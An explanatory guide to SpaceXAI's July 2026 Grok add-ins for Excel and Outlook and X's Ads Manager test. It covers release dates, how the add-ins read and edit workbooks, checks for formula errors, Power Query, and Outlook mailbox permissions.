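# Grok in Excel, Outlook and X Ads Manager: the July 2026 releases

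## What did SpaceXAI and X release in July 2026?

In July 2026, Grok, the AI assistant from Elon Musk's companies, was added to three more workplace programs. SpaceXAI, the AI unit of SpaceX, announced a Grok side panel for Microsoft Excel on July 20 and another for Microsoft Outlook on July 21. By then, X (formerly Twitter) had begun testing a Grok assistant with some advertisers in Ads Manager, its tool for creating, running and measuring ad campaigns.

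According to SpaceXAI's *Grok for Excel* (2026), users can select a range of cells and ask what changed and why, or describe a calculation in plain English and have Grok write the formula. In Outlook, Grok summarises long threads, drafts replies and tidies the mailbox, but leaves sending to the user, according to the company's *Grok for Outlook* (2026). In Ads Manager, it answers advertisers' questions about their campaign strategy, the trade publication Social Media Today reported.

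### The company and its names

Grok is a family of language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text and other data to produce text) and the assistant that runs on them. Its developer, xAI, bought X in a deal that took effect on March 28, 2025, and SpaceX's purchase of xAI took effect on February 2, 2026. Both dates come from SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on June 3 before selling shares to the public. SpaceX accounts for both purchases as deals between entities under common control, and reports Grok, X and the computing infrastructure behind them together as one "AI segment". Musk, SpaceX's founder and chief executive, expected to hold about 82 percent of the votes after the share sale.

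So the Office products and the advertising test come from the same segment of the same company, even though the Office products carry SpaceXAI's name and the test carries X's.

The AI unit changed its name twice within the year. In May, Musk said xAI would no longer be a separate company under SpaceX, and on July 6 its X account announced the new name, SpaceXAI (Engadget, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, 2026). The Excel announcement followed two weeks later. On October 4, Musk said SpaceXAI would become SpaceXSI, after President Donald Trump had called for a shift to the term "Super Intelligence" (Chu, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*, 2026). The unit's X account soon took the full name, SpaceX Super Intelligence, The Standard in Hong Kong reported.

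Cybernews' *Musk renames SpaceXAI following Trump's “super intelligence” demand* reports that the company also changed the name on its website and in its privacy policy. July is the better date for the earlier change, from xAI to SpaceXAI, because Engadget reproduced the company's own post of July 6 and The Standard also gives July. Cybernews dates that change to February, the month of the acquisition.

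All three names are still in use, so the name on a page doesn't reliably show how old the page is. Social Media Today wrote of "xAI's Grok chatbot" after the July change, and Microsoft's store lists the add-ins under SpaceXAI. SpaceXSI has put its newest name on a page of privacy statistics for 2025, when it was still called xAI.

### Add-ins, side panels and listings

An add-in is a small web application that runs inside an Office program and lets another company's tool appear among Microsoft's own commands. Users can add one from the Microsoft Marketplace, an online store for such tools, or an administrator can install it for a whole organisation.

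After that, a Grok button appears on the Home tab of Excel's ribbon, the strip of commands above the sheet. The button opens a side panel where the user types requests and reads the replies. The user signs in once. SpaceXAI's main selling point, on its product page *Grok in Excel*, is that nobody has to export a file or copy a table into a separate chat window. Grok works on the open workbook, and its changes appear there as ordinary edits. The Outlook version puts the same kind of panel beside the inbox.

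Each add-in also has a listing on Marketplace, Microsoft's store, with the developer's description, terms of use and a short notice of what the software may read, change or send. On the Excel listing, SpaceXAI restricts use to certain paid plans. The notice there has two entries, one for reading and changing the document and one for sending data over the internet. The Outlook listing, also from SpaceXAI, has a longer notice because a mailbox holds other people's names, addresses and words as well as the user's.

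SpaceXAI writes an announcement to attract users. A listing is worth reading separately because its permission notice shows users or administrators what they are agreeing to before they install anything.

### From April to July 24

The July products arrived in the middle of a longer run of releases.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 20 | Musk posts that Grok add-ins for Excel, PowerPoint and Word are "coming soon" |
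| June 16 | SpaceXAI announces the PowerPoint add-in |
| June 18 | SpaceXAI announces the Word add-in |
| July 8 | SpaceXAI publishes its page introducing the model Grok 4.5 |
| July 16 | Social Media Today reports the Grok test in X Ads Manager |
| July 20 | SpaceXAI announces the Excel add-in |
| July 21 | SpaceXAI announces the Outlook add-in |
| July 24 | SpaceXAI announces an add-on for Google Workspace |

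In April, Musk reposted a demonstration by Matthew Dabit, a senior engineer at the company, and added a single line saying that more was on the way. PC Watch's *GrokのExcel/PowerPoint/Word用プラグインが近日公開* (2026) reports that the demonstration showed Grok 4.3 turning a neuroscience paper on brain stimulation into a nine-slide presentation within minutes. Musk's post named Excel, PowerPoint and Word, followed by an ellipsis, but did not mention Outlook.

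SpaceXAI released the PowerPoint add-in first. *Grok for PowerPoint* (2026) describes it as a tool for turning an outline into a full deck, with diagrams, images and research from the web or X. Two days later, *Grok for Word* (2026) introduced an add-in for turning rough notes into structured documents. Both add-ins, like the one for Excel, can use connectors, which are links that the user authorises between Grok and another service, such as Google Drive or Microsoft's file-sharing service SharePoint. Through these links, Grok can draw on material beyond the open file.

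Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Website*, an outside log of changes to SpaceXAI's site, lists the page introducing Grok 4.5 as new on July 8. Its July 16 entry records that the company had changed the page's displayed date to July 16. The later date may be why TechRadar's *SpaceXAI has built a Microsoft Excel Grok plug-in, for some reason* placed the Excel news "days after" the model's launch, when the gap from July 8 was twelve days.

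SpaceXAI did not name a model in its announcements of the Excel and Outlook add-ins, so the timing of the releases alone does not show that the add-ins run on the new model. TechRadar quoted the company praising Grok's ability to build complex Excel models, but that praise was about Grok Build, another SpaceXAI product.

The log's dates for the three later announcements match those on the company's own posts: Excel on July 20, Outlook on July 21 and Google Workspace on July 24. Google Workspace is Google's rival to Microsoft Office, and SpaceXAI's *Grok in Google Workspace* (2026) introduced a single add-on for Sheets, Slides and Docs. In just over five weeks, SpaceXAI had announced Grok for the main programs of both office suites.

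In April, X launched a rebuilt version of Ads Manager with AI-powered guidance at every level and called it the biggest change to its advertising system in the company's history, according to Social Media Today. The Grok test in July added a chatbot to this version.

### When Excel users could first install Grok

SpaceXAI's earlier posts suggest that Grok was available in Excel by mid-June, before the company announced it on July 20. SpaceXAI ended its June 16 PowerPoint announcement by saying Grok was "Also available for Word and Excel", and its June 18 Word announcement with a similar line naming PowerPoint and Excel. But it began its July 20 post with "Today we're bringing Grok into Microsoft Excel", and TechRadar accordingly reported that the company had "just launched" the add-in.

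A company can edit an old post, so a closing line alone is weak evidence. But the June lines leave out Outlook, and anyone who updated them after July 21 would presumably have added it, as SpaceXAI did at the foot of its Google Workspace post. Roboin's *xAI brings Grok to PowerPoint with support for slide creation* (2026), a news report of June 17, also describes the Word and Excel versions as already released. Together, these are good evidence that Excel users could install Grok about a month before the post that introduced it. The exact day is less certain because SpaceXAI didn't give one.

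The same thing happened with Word on a smaller scale. SpaceXAI listed it as available on June 16, then announced on June 18 that it was bringing Grok into Word "today". Similarly, the Google store listing for SpaceXAI's *Grok for Google Workspace* was last updated on July 21, three days before the announcement. The update does not prove that the public could already install the add-on, but the pattern suggests that "today" in these posts means the day SpaceXAI chose to publicise a product, which may well have been in the store for some time.

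Asianet Newsable added to the confusion on July 24 by reporting that SpaceXAI had introduced its Excel, Word and PowerPoint add-ins "last week". SpaceXAI had announced the Excel add-in that Monday, July 20, and the other two more than a month before the article.

Grok might have had access to a firm's spreadsheets as early as mid-June if staff there can install add-ins themselves. SpaceXAI did not mention the June release in its July post or list any changes since, so the July version may have been an improvement or the same software. This makes reviews of the add-in harder to compare.

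### Announcement, test and general availability

A product announcement, a limited test and general availability give people different access to a product, though journalists tend to call all three launches. An announcement is a company's public statement about a product, and it can come before or after the product itself. In a limited test, the company chooses who gets access. General availability means that anyone who meets the published terms can get the product without an invitation.

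The Excel add-in was announced on July 20 but had become generally available before July. SpaceXAI seems to have announced and released the Outlook add-in at the same time. It opened that add-in on July 21 to everyone with a paid subscription to X or SuperGrok, its paid Grok service, and had not mentioned an Outlook version in its earlier Office posts. The Excel add-in also works only for paying subscribers, although it is free to install, as TechRadar pointed out.

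The Ads Manager assistant was a limited test, and there is less public evidence for it. X notified some of its advertisers. Social Media Today learned of this from an image that the account testingcatalog had posted on Threads. A day after that report, Fernandez (2026) warned in *X begins beta test of Grok-powered guidance in Ads Manager* that most advertising accounts would not see the new features. Fernandez relied on Social Media Today, so the second article does not independently confirm the first.

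Social Media Today did not say how many advertisers were in the test or give a date for a wider release. If an advertiser could not find Grok in Ads Manager that July, X had most likely left their account out of the test.

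## How does Grok work inside an Excel workbook?

When a user types a request in the side panel, the add-in collects cells from the sheet, and Grok's language model produces an answer for the panel or an edit for the workbook. SpaceXAI describes the request and the result as the user sees them. Most of the steps in between follow from how Microsoft lets any outside company connect software to Excel.

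### One request from start to finish

A small company's budget, for example, has labels in column A and figures in column B. Cell B1 holds first-month revenue of $100,000, B2 monthly growth of 3%, B3 the cost of goods as 40% of revenue, and B4 fixed costs of $45,000 a month. A formula in B5 calculates the profit for month 12. The owner selects A1 to B5 and asks Grok to rerun the forecast with 1% growth and fixed costs of $50,000.

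| Step | What happens | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The owner selects cells and types an instruction in the side panel | SpaceXAI describes it |
| Reading | The add-in asks Excel for the contents of the cells | SpaceXAI describes the result, Microsoft the method |
| Sending | The add-in passes the instruction and the cell contents to the model | Inference from the add-in's design and permissions |
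| Reply | The model produces an answer or calls for an edit | SpaceXAI describes the result but not the exchange |
| Writing | The add-in gives Excel commands that change cells or add a chart | SpaceXAI describes the result, Microsoft the method |
| Recalculation | Excel works out every formula that depends on the changed cells | Ordinary Excel behaviour |

SpaceXAI has not described how the cell contents reach the model. But on Marketplace, it lists sending data over the internet as one of the add-in's capabilities, and models like Grok run in data centres.

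The company also has not published the format the model uses to request an edit. In assistants of this kind, the model usually writes a structured request, such as a cell address and the formula to put there, and ordinary program code carries it out. If Grok works the same way, every change the model makes to the workbook goes through the commands that any other add-in would use.

### How the add-in reads cells

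An Office add-in has two parts, a manifest and a web application, according to Microsoft's *Office Add-ins platform overview*. The manifest is a file that lists the add-in's name, buttons and required permissions. The web application runs from the developer's server. Excel uses the manifest to place the buttons on the ribbon, then loads the application's code when the user needs it.

This arrangement lets SpaceXAI change how Grok behaves in Excel without users having to install an update, so two people who try the add-in a month apart may get different versions.

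The code runs in a webview, a browser window inside Excel that runs as a separate process, so it has to use Office.js, Microsoft's library of commands for add-ins, to read the sheet. According to Microsoft's *Application-specific API model*, the code first creates a stand-in for the selected range and lists the properties to load. The stand-in holds no data from the sheet until the code calls sync(), which sends the waiting requests to Excel and brings back the results.

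What an add-in learns about a cell depends on which property it reads. Microsoft's *Set and get range values, text, or formulas* uses a sample sheet that lists groceries, with a total of 97.3 at the bottom. If an add-in requests the total cell's value, it gets the number 97.3, and if it requests the text, it gets whatever the cell displays. Only a request for the formula returns =SUM(E3:E5), which shows how Excel calculated the total and which rows it included.

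Suppose the growth rate in the budget is 1.25%, but the owner has formatted the cell to show no decimals, so the screen shows 1%. With the higher fixed costs, an assistant that calculated from only the displayed text would put month-12 profit at about $16,940. Excel would use the stored 1.25% and get about $18,785.

Grok must read formulas at least some of the time, because SpaceXAI says it can explain calculations. The company hasn't said which property the add-in loads for each kind of request. The owner can check whether Grok has read the formula in B5 by asking it to repeat the formula exactly, then comparing the reply with the formula bar.

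It is also somewhat unclear how much of a workbook Grok reads. SpaceXAI promises that Grok "Reads only the ranges you pick", but Excel does not impose that limit, so it would have to come from SpaceXAI's own code. Microsoft's code samples read cells by sheet name and address without the user selecting them, and the permission on Marketplace covers the document.

A strict limit would also cause problems in ordinary use. If the owner selected only B5, Grok would receive a formula that refers to B1 through B4 but not the numbers in those cells. SpaceXAI has not explained whether Grok would fetch those cells, ask for them or answer without them. It's safer to select the inputs, the result and their labels together.

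### How an edit reaches the sheet

The add-in writes to a workbook much as it reads from one. Its code queues up commands, such as "put this formula in B5" or "colour this cell yellow", and the sheet doesn't change until the code calls sync(). Microsoft advises developers to batch as many changes as possible, because each sync() call takes time. A one-sentence request can therefore change hundreds of cells almost at once.

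The code can write either a fixed value or a formula into a cell. If it writes the value 16,940 into B5, that number stays there even after the owner corrects the revenue in B1. A formula would recalculate, and it leaves the arithmetic to Excel, so the language model only has to set up the calculation correctly. SpaceXAI promises "Real formulas in the formula bar", the better of the two designs, and the owner can click on a cell to check that it contains a formula.

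An answer in the side panel needs more care because SpaceXAI has not said whether its figures come from an Excel formula, a separate calculation or the language model itself. Microsoft gave relevant advice about its own AI cell function, which sent a prompt to a language model and put the reply in the sheet. In *COPILOT Function*, the company told users to choose ordinary formulas for any task that needed accuracy or reproducibility, and warned that results could change even if the inputs stayed the same.

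Microsoft has since decided to drop that function, which never got beyond preview channels, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft Drops Excel COPILOT()*. The advice still makes sense for numbers a model produces itself, but it applies much less to formulas the model writes, because a formula gives the same result for the same inputs whoever wrote it. When a number matters, the workbook's owner is better off asking Grok to put a formula in the sheet than relying on a figure in the chat.

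Excel's undo command may not reverse every change Grok makes. SpaceXAI describes these changes as normal edits, but Microsoft does not guarantee that undo will work for any add-in. Some Office.js commands support undo and others don't. When an add-in uses one that doesn't, Excel clears its list of past actions, and the user can no longer undo that change or anything done before it. Microsoft advises developers not to design add-ins that rely on undo.

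In *Grok in Word*, SpaceXAI promises users of its Word add-in a before-and-after view of every change and a choice to keep or undo each one. For Excel, the company mentions only a flag on changed cells, and only in connection with scenarios, so it is sensible to save a copy of the workbook before giving Grok a large editing job.

### What Grok can do with the data

If the user asks about a range of sales figures, Grok can work out from the cells that sales fell by a tenth and that the northern region accounts for most of the fall. Explaining why sales fell is harder. If the sheet holds only sales by region, an explanation such as a competitor's price cut is a guess unless Grok found it elsewhere.

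SpaceXAI says Grok cites the cells its answers came from. In a large sheet, this can save a reader several minutes of looking for the source of a figure. It also makes misreadings easier to spot, such as an answer about this year's sales that cites last year's column. SpaceXAI has not said how the add-in produces the citations. If the model writes the cell addresses itself, they could be wrong too, so it is worth clicking through to the cell.

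SpaceXAI's own examples of formula requests are simple averages, sorts and fills. A common mistake with fills, which copy a formula down a column, is to leave out the dollar signs that stop Excel from shifting a cell reference down with each row. For example, if a formula multiplies each sale by the tax rate in C1 but refers to that cell as C1 instead of $C$1, the copy in the next row will use C2. Only the first row will be right, so checking the last row as well will catch the mistake.

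On Marketplace, SpaceXAI adds that Grok can clean and transform data. Cleaning includes removing duplicate rows, trimming stray spaces and putting dates into one format. Many of these jobs require a decision that depends on information outside the data. For example, 03/04/2026 means March 4 in the United States and April 3 in Britain. If a program converts a whole column using the wrong convention, the error can be hard to notice because the dates will all be in the same format.

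SpaceXAI does not say whether Grok puts cleaned data in a new column or writes over the original. Asking for a new column or sheet is safer, because the original entries are the only means of checking the result. Counting the rows before and after will show whether any have disappeared. Sorting a column of names without the neighbouring column of salaries may put every name beside the wrong salary.

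Grok can also add charts to the sheet and build PivotTables, which are tables that summarize rows by category, such as sales by region and month. Microsoft's *Excel JavaScript API overview* lists both among the features that add-ins can work with. A chart or PivotTable can look complete even if its source range misses the last rows of data, such as December's sales, so the range is worth checking.

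Web search and connectors let Grok use material from outside the workbook, including recent emails. The owner of the budget might ask for a current exchange rate, or for the rent figure in a landlord's email. This can save a lot of copying, but the number then has no source cell in the workbook for Grok to cite. The user should have Grok write the source and its date in the next cell, so that a colleague who opens the file in six months can trace the number.

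### A scenario with a mistake in it

SpaceXAI says that "One line rebuilds the scenario" and that Grok flags the cells it changed. The budget shows what this can and can't protect against. The formula for month-12 profit is:

first-month revenue × (1 + monthly growth)^11 × (1 − cost of goods share) − fixed costs

The exponent is 11 because revenue grows only eleven times between month 1 and month 12. In Excel, B5 would hold =B1*(1+B2)^11*(1-B3)-B4.

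| | Original budget | Lower growth, higher costs | Same scenario, growth applied 12 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly growth | 3% | 1% | 1% |
| Month-12 revenue | $138,423 | $111,567 | $112,683 |
| Cost of goods | $55,369 | $44,627 | $45,073 |
| Fixed costs | $45,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Month-12 profit | $38,054 | $16,940 | $17,610 |

The correct answer to the owner's request is $16,940. Profit falls by $21,114, of which $5,000 comes from higher fixed costs and $16,114 from slower growth.

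Now suppose that Grok rewrites the formula while rebuilding the scenario and uses 12 as the exponent, an easy mistake because the request is about month 12. The result is $17,610, about $669 or 4% too high. Excel shows no error message, since the formula is valid. Few people would suspect the result, because profit has gone down, as the owner expected, and by a believable amount.

The cell citations would not help either. Whether the exponent is 11 or 12, the answer draws on the same four cells, B1 to B4, and all four hold the right numbers. The owner could check every citation and still have the wrong profit. Citations show only where the numbers came from, so someone has to look at the calculation to find out whether Grok combined them properly.

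The surest check is to build the forecast a second way. The owner enters =B1 in D1 and =D1*(1+$B$2) in D2, then fills that formula down to D12. Each row is one month, so there is no exponent to get wrong. D12 shows revenue of $111,567, and after subtracting 40% for the cost of goods and $50,000 for fixed costs, the owner gets $16,940. The two results differ, so the owner knows to read the formula in B5.

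A quicker check is to put the old assumptions back. With 3% growth and fixed costs of $45,000, the sheet should return to the original $38,054. The faulty formula gives $40,546. The gap is now almost $2,500 because an extra month of growth adds more at a higher rate. This check works only if the original figure is right, so it suits a budget that someone has already reviewed.

Some checks that seem reasonable would miss the mistake. If the owner sets growth to zero, both formulas give the correct profit of $10,000, because 1 multiplied by itself any number of times is still 1. Raising fixed costs by $1,000 also lowers profit by $1,000 in both versions. A test can find this error only if its result depends on how many times the formula applies the growth rate.

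The owner could also avoid the problem by telling Grok to change B2 and B4 and leave every formula alone. Excel would then recalculate B5 with its existing formula. The flags would be more useful here, because a flag on B5 might mean that Grok had changed the formula against instructions. SpaceXAI has not said whether Grok flags only the cells it edits or also those whose results change, so the owner would still need to check the formula bar.

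Asking for the new scenario in column C, next to the original, is better still, because it keeps the first forecast and lets the owner compare the two sets of assumptions and formulas.

### Macros and very large workbooks

SpaceXAI does not mention macros in its description of the Excel add-in. Macros are small programs that people store in a workbook to automate tasks, usually written in a language called VBA. Microsoft treats VBA as a separate way of extending Office and does not list macros among the main features of Excel add-ins. Grok can probably write VBA code in the side panel for the user to copy into Excel's editor, as other chatbots can. But the add-in's flags may not cover what a macro does once the user runs it.

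Grok's edits could also disrupt a workbook's existing macros. When someone inserts a column, Excel updates formulas that refer to the moved cells, but not cell addresses typed into a macro. If Grok inserts a column to hold cleaned data, an old macro may then read or overwrite the wrong column. In a workbook that relies on macros, new material should go on a separate sheet.

SpaceXAI has not published a size limit for workbooks, but Microsoft sets some limits for all Excel add-ins. An add-in can read at most 5,000,000 cells at a time, or 100,000 rows of 50 columns. In Excel on the web, each request or response can carry at most 5 megabytes. At roughly ten characters a cell, that is about half a million cells, or 10,000 rows of 50 columns.

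Developers can get around these limits by splitting a large job into smaller pieces. They also have to keep the add-in responsive, because on Windows and Mac, Office restarts all the add-ins in a document and warns the user if one stops responding for five seconds.

Even if the add-in can read every cell, the model may not be able to process them all at once, because language models can handle only a limited amount of text in one request. An add-in might deal with a very long table by sending a sample, summarising it in parts or having Excel do the calculation. SpaceXAI doesn't say what Grok does. This matters because an answer based on the first 5,000 rows of a table can look just like one based on all 80,000.

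A user can check whether Grok covered the whole table by asking it how many rows it used and what the column adds up to, then comparing the answers with the results of Excel's ROWS and SUM functions. If both match, that is fairly good evidence that it did. For a simple total or average in a table of that size, it is easier to ask Grok for a formula, which Excel will apply to every row in the range.

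### When Power Query is the better choice

Power Query is Excel's built-in tool for importing and reshaping data. SpaceXAI has not said whether Grok can work with it, and Microsoft's programming interface gives add-ins little access to it. According to Microsoft's *Excel.Query class*, an add-in can read a query's name, the time of its last refresh, the number of rows it loaded and any error message. The interface has no command for reading or changing the query's steps. The commands to refresh or delete a query are in preview, and Microsoft tells developers not to use them in finished products.

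This gap seems to have lasted until shortly before Grok's launch in Excel. On June 10, folotp (2026) posted *Office.js API support for Power Query editing (enable Copilot & AI integration)* on Microsoft's community forum, asking the company to let add-ins read, create and edit queries. The post complained that AI assistants could not explain an existing query or build a new one. It slightly overstates the problem, since it also asks for access to query names and error messages, which Microsoft's reference already lists, but the reference is consistent with its main complaint.

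The gap matters most for recurring cleaning jobs. Suppose an online shop exports its orders every month, and someone has to delete three lines at the top, correct the dates, remove cancelled orders and split one column into two. Grok may do this well in July, but in August the user has to ask again, and the model has to interpret the request and the data again.

A small difference in interpretation can change the results. Suppose a column contains 10, 20 and "N/A". If Grok treats "N/A" as blank, the average is 15. If it treats it as zero, the average is 10. If it uses one method in July and the other in August, the report will show a change in the business that never happened.

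Power Query avoids this by saving the steps used to transform the data. Microsoft's *About Power Query in Excel* explains that the program records and labels each transformation as a step and leaves the source data unchanged. The user can inspect or change any step. When new data arrives, the user refreshes the query, and Excel reruns every step in the same order. If the shop renames a column, a step that depends on the old name will usually stop with an error that the user is unlikely to miss.

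If a user mistakenly tells Power Query to treat "N/A" as zero, it will do so every month. But the instruction stays visible in the list of steps, where a colleague can find it, and one correction fixes all later reports. SpaceXAI doesn't describe a similar record of the steps Grok takes when it cleans a sheet.

Grok is more attractive for a messy file that needs cleaning only once, since building a query may take longer than the cleaning itself. It also suits work that fixed rules handle badly, such as sorting customers' comments into complaints, questions and praise. Microsoft recommended its own AI function for similar tasks, where users didn't need exact, repeatable results.

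For a monthly job, the user can have Grok look at a sample of the export and suggest what needs cleaning, then build those steps in Power Query. The user doesn't have to write code for most steps, because Power Query writes it as they pick commands from the menus. For the rest, Microsoft's *What is Power Query?* points to the Advanced Editor, where users can change the code directly. Grok could draft that code in the side panel for the user to paste in, though SpaceXAI doesn't advertise this.

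TechRadar reports that the Grok add-in supports Excel 2019 on the Mac, but Microsoft does not offer Power Query in that version. People using it can get much of the same benefit from ordinary formulas. They can paste each month's export into one sheet and keep the cleaning formulas in another. Grok can help write the formulas once, and Excel can apply them every month.

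## What does Grok do in Outlook, and which messages can it reach?

SpaceXAI promises that Grok won't send mail from Outlook by itself, but hasn't said whether Grok asks before moving messages or marking them as junk. It is also unclear how much of the mailbox Grok can reach, because SpaceXAI's Marketplace description of the add-in conflicts with the permission notice on the same page.

### Summaries, replies and research

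A user can open a week-long thread and ask Grok what happened. According to SpaceXAI, Grok replies with the decisions, the person responsible for each task and anything still waiting on the user. Someone back from a week's leave may benefit most from the list of unanswered questions, which are hard to find in forty messages.

Grok can write a reply from a few rough words. If the user types "thurs no, mon ok, need figures first", Grok might write a polite note that turns down Thursday, accepts Monday and asks for the figures before the meeting. The user can then ask for a warmer tone, a shorter subject line or different recipients. Grok can also write new messages.

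The word "first" in that request is ambiguous, because the user may want the figures before the meeting or before agreeing to meet. The draft will read smoothly either way, so the user has to check what it commits them to, especially dates, amounts and promises. They also have to check the recipients, because a good message can still go to the wrong person. SpaceXAI doesn't mention any warning when Grok adds someone who wasn't on the thread.

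SpaceXAI says Grok's drafts match the way the user writes, but doesn't say where Grok gets samples of their writing. The user's earlier replies in the open thread might be enough. If the user hasn't written in the thread, Grok would need other mail, such as messages in the sent folder. Anthropic says its Claude add-in for Outlook reads the user's recent sent mail once, if the user agrees, and writes a style guide that the user can edit.

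Grok also reads attachments, though SpaceXAI does not list the file types. Claude's add-in reads Word and Excel attachments in the side panel but not PDFs, so Grok may also lack support for a common format. A quick way to check whether Grok has read all of a long file is to ask about a detail on the last page.

Grok can search the web and X for information outside the mailbox. If a customer complains that a delivery company's website is down, the user can ask Grok whether others are reporting the same problem and include the answer in the reply. Posts on X may be wrong or out of date, so it makes sense to ask for the source before sending the answer.

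SpaceXAI does not mention scheduling meetings among the add-in's functions. It offers access to the Outlook calendar through a separate connector.

### What waits for approval

Grok can also go through recent mail in one pass, archiving finished conversations, moving unwanted mail to junk and pointing out the messages that need a reply. SpaceXAI hasn't said how far back "recent" goes or how many messages one pass can cover.

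| Action | Does Grok wait for the user? |
|---|---|
| Sending a message | Yes, according to SpaceXAI |
| Writing or changing a draft | Not necessarily, but the draft stays unsent |
| Archiving or moving messages | SpaceXAI hasn't said |
| Marking messages as junk | SpaceXAI hasn't said |
| Deleting messages | Unclear, and SpaceXAI doesn't list this function |

The stated rule is that "nothing sends until you hit send." TechRadar also reports that the Office add-ins have no autonomous features such as sending an email, although it doesn't describe a test. The limit comes from SpaceXAI's design, because Outlook lets add-ins send mail with a command in version 1.15 of Microsoft's set of Outlook commands for developers.

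SpaceXAI doesn't make clear whether Grok waits for approval before moving or junking messages. On Marketplace, the company writes that Grok "prepares drafts and actions" and that the user sends when ready, which could mean that Grok lists the planned moves and waits. But sending applies only to drafts, and in its launch post the company describes Grok archiving and junking messages itself. Until SpaceXAI clarifies this, it is safer to assume that a sweep may change the mailbox immediately.

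A short news item on the Russian technology site iXBT, *Сначала Excel, теперь Outlook* (2026), reports that Grok archives, deletes, flags or moves messages. SpaceXAI doesn't mention deleting or flagging in its launch post or on Marketplace, so the iXBT item is weak evidence that the add-in can do either.

A sweep requires a judgment about every message, and some are hard to judge. Suppose a thread ends with "Perfect, thanks!" and looks finished, but three messages earlier the user promised to send a contract by Monday. If Grok archives the thread, it stays in the mailbox but leaves the inbox, and the user may forget to send the contract.

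Junking a message by mistake can do more damage. Few people read their junk folder, and many mail services empty it automatically after a set time. A first message from a new supplier can look like advertising. SpaceXAI hasn't said whether Grok also blocks the sender. If it does, later messages wouldn't reach the inbox either.

A safer request is "List what you would archive or junk, and don't move anything yet." The user can then approve the newsletters as a group and review the rest one by one. It also helps to start with a few days of mail and check the archive and junk folders afterwards. Mail from strangers needs the most care, partly because it may contain prompt injection, which is text that an AI system follows as if the user had written it.

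### The conflict on Marketplace

SpaceXAI says in its Marketplace description that Grok can read "messages and your inbox" and triage mail by moving or organising items. The permission notice on the same page covers only the active message, the one the user has open. Grok may read and change that message's body, subject, sender, recipients and attachment information. According to the notice, "Other items in your mailbox can't be read or modified."

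The two statements can't both be true of the add-in as a whole. If Grok could reach only the open message, it couldn't find or archive the rest of the backlog.

Microsoft's rules for Outlook add-ins help explain the notice. A developer must request one of four permission levels in the add-in's manifest, and each level includes everything in the levels below it. The table's last column applies Microsoft's definitions to Grok's functions.

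| Permission level | What the add-in can do through Outlook | What this would allow Grok to do |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Use commands that reveal nothing specific about the user or the message | Search the web from the side panel |
| Read item | Read the current message, including its recipients and attachments | Summarise the open message |
| Read/write item | Change the current message and add or remove attachments | Draft a reply and change its subject or recipients |
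| Read/write mailbox | Find, read, create, move, junk and send items across the mailbox | Sweep the inbox |

Grok's notice fits the read/write item level. The listing for Anthropic's *Claude for Outlook* has the same notice, word for word, so it is probably standard text that Marketplace shows for every add-in at that level.

The listing for Folder Suggest, an add-in that files messages into folders, has a different notice: the add-in can read or modify any item in the mailbox and create new items. That fits the read/write mailbox permission level. So the notices seem to be based on the permission in the manifest, not the developer's description.

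This still doesn't explain the sweep. If SpaceXAI requested only the read/write item permission, Grok needs another way to reach the rest of the mailbox.

### A separate sign-in is the likely explanation

Microsoft Graph, an online interface to the data in Microsoft's cloud services, lets an add-in request messages the user hasn't opened. Microsoft tells developers to use Graph when Outlook's own commands don't provide the data an add-in needs. The add-in must first obtain an access token, a digital pass that Microsoft issues for particular kinds of data.

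Developers also have less reason to use the older method. The read/write mailbox level used to give add-ins a token for the whole mailbox, but Microsoft has turned those tokens off for all Microsoft 365 organisations. The tokens still work for companies that run Microsoft's Exchange mail server on their own premises. For everyone else, Microsoft recommends a separate sign-in.

Anthropic confirms that it built Claude's add-in this way. Claude reads the open message through Office.js, the same library of commands that Excel add-ins use, and uses Graph to search the mailbox, retrieve whole threads and move or flag messages. The Graph connection needs its own approval, which in some organisations only an administrator can give. Without it, Claude can still help with the open message, but the mailbox-wide features stay off.

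Claude therefore has the same Marketplace notice as Grok but can still read and move other messages. The notice covers only the access that Outlook gives the add-in directly, not access that the user or an administrator approves through Graph. Someone who reads only the notice would reasonably but wrongly conclude that Claude can't access the rest of the mailbox.

Grok probably works the same way, but SpaceXAI has not confirmed this. The company does have a connector that can do what a sweep requires. *Outlook Mail & Calendar*, SpaceXAI's help page for the connector, explains that Grok can search a mailbox, read full messages and move them between folders in batches. Users set up the connector on Grok's website by signing in to a Microsoft work or school account and accepting a list of permissions.

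SpaceXAI says Grok in Word can use connectors to draft a document from recent emails, so it would be odd if Grok in Outlook could reach only the open message.

The iXBT article gives a little more support, since it reports that Grok handles mail after the user connects an account. But that account may just be the Grok account that every user needs, and the article doesn't mention Microsoft's permission screen.

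Another possible explanation, though a poor one, for the sweep is a feature that lets an add-in work on several messages the user has selected, up to 100 at a time according to Microsoft's *Activate your Outlook add-in on multiple messages*. To use it, the developer has to request the read/write mailbox level, which should produce a notice like Folder Suggest's. The add-in can also generally only read the selected messages and change their categories, so it would still need something like Graph to move them.

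SpaceXAI may also have exaggerated what Grok can do, or left an outdated permission in its Marketplace listing. But the company describes mailbox-wide work in both the listing and its launch post, and Claude's example shows that the listing's description and permission can both be accurate.

### What the extra access would include

If Grok does use a separate sign-in, the permissions on Microsoft's approval screen matter more than the Marketplace notice. Two of them have similar names but allow very different things:

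- **Mail.ReadWrite** lets an application read, create, change and delete messages and drafts.
- **Mail.Send** lets it send messages on the user's behalf.

SpaceXAI's connector requests both Mail.ReadWrite and Mail.Send, and the company lists sending, replying to all and forwarding among the connector's functions. Anthropic's Outlook add-in for Claude requests Mail.ReadWrite but not Mail.Send, so it can't send mail through its own Graph access, regardless of the model's output.

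SpaceXAI has not said whether the Outlook add-in uses this connector or its own sign-in. If it uses the connector, Grok has permission to send mail (Mail.Send), and only the add-in's design makes it wait for the user, so a mistake in that design could send a message without the user's approval. Without Mail.Send, Microsoft's permission check would block the message, at least if the add-in tried to send it through Graph.

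The promise that nothing sends without the user also applies only to the add-in. Someone who has connected Outlook on Grok's website has given Grok permission to send email, whether or not they install the add-in. Grok Bot is a separate product with its own link to Outlook, according to a reply in the forum thread *Access to Microsoft Products in Grok Bot*. A complaint that "Grok sent an email" might concern any of the three.

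Administrators would need to check both the Exchange admin center, which shows the permission in the add-in's manifest, and "Enterprise applications" in Microsoft's identity portal, where SpaceXAI tells them to approve the connector. Removing the add-in from Outlook may not cancel the connector's approval. Users can disconnect the connector on Grok's website or revoke its access from their Microsoft account.

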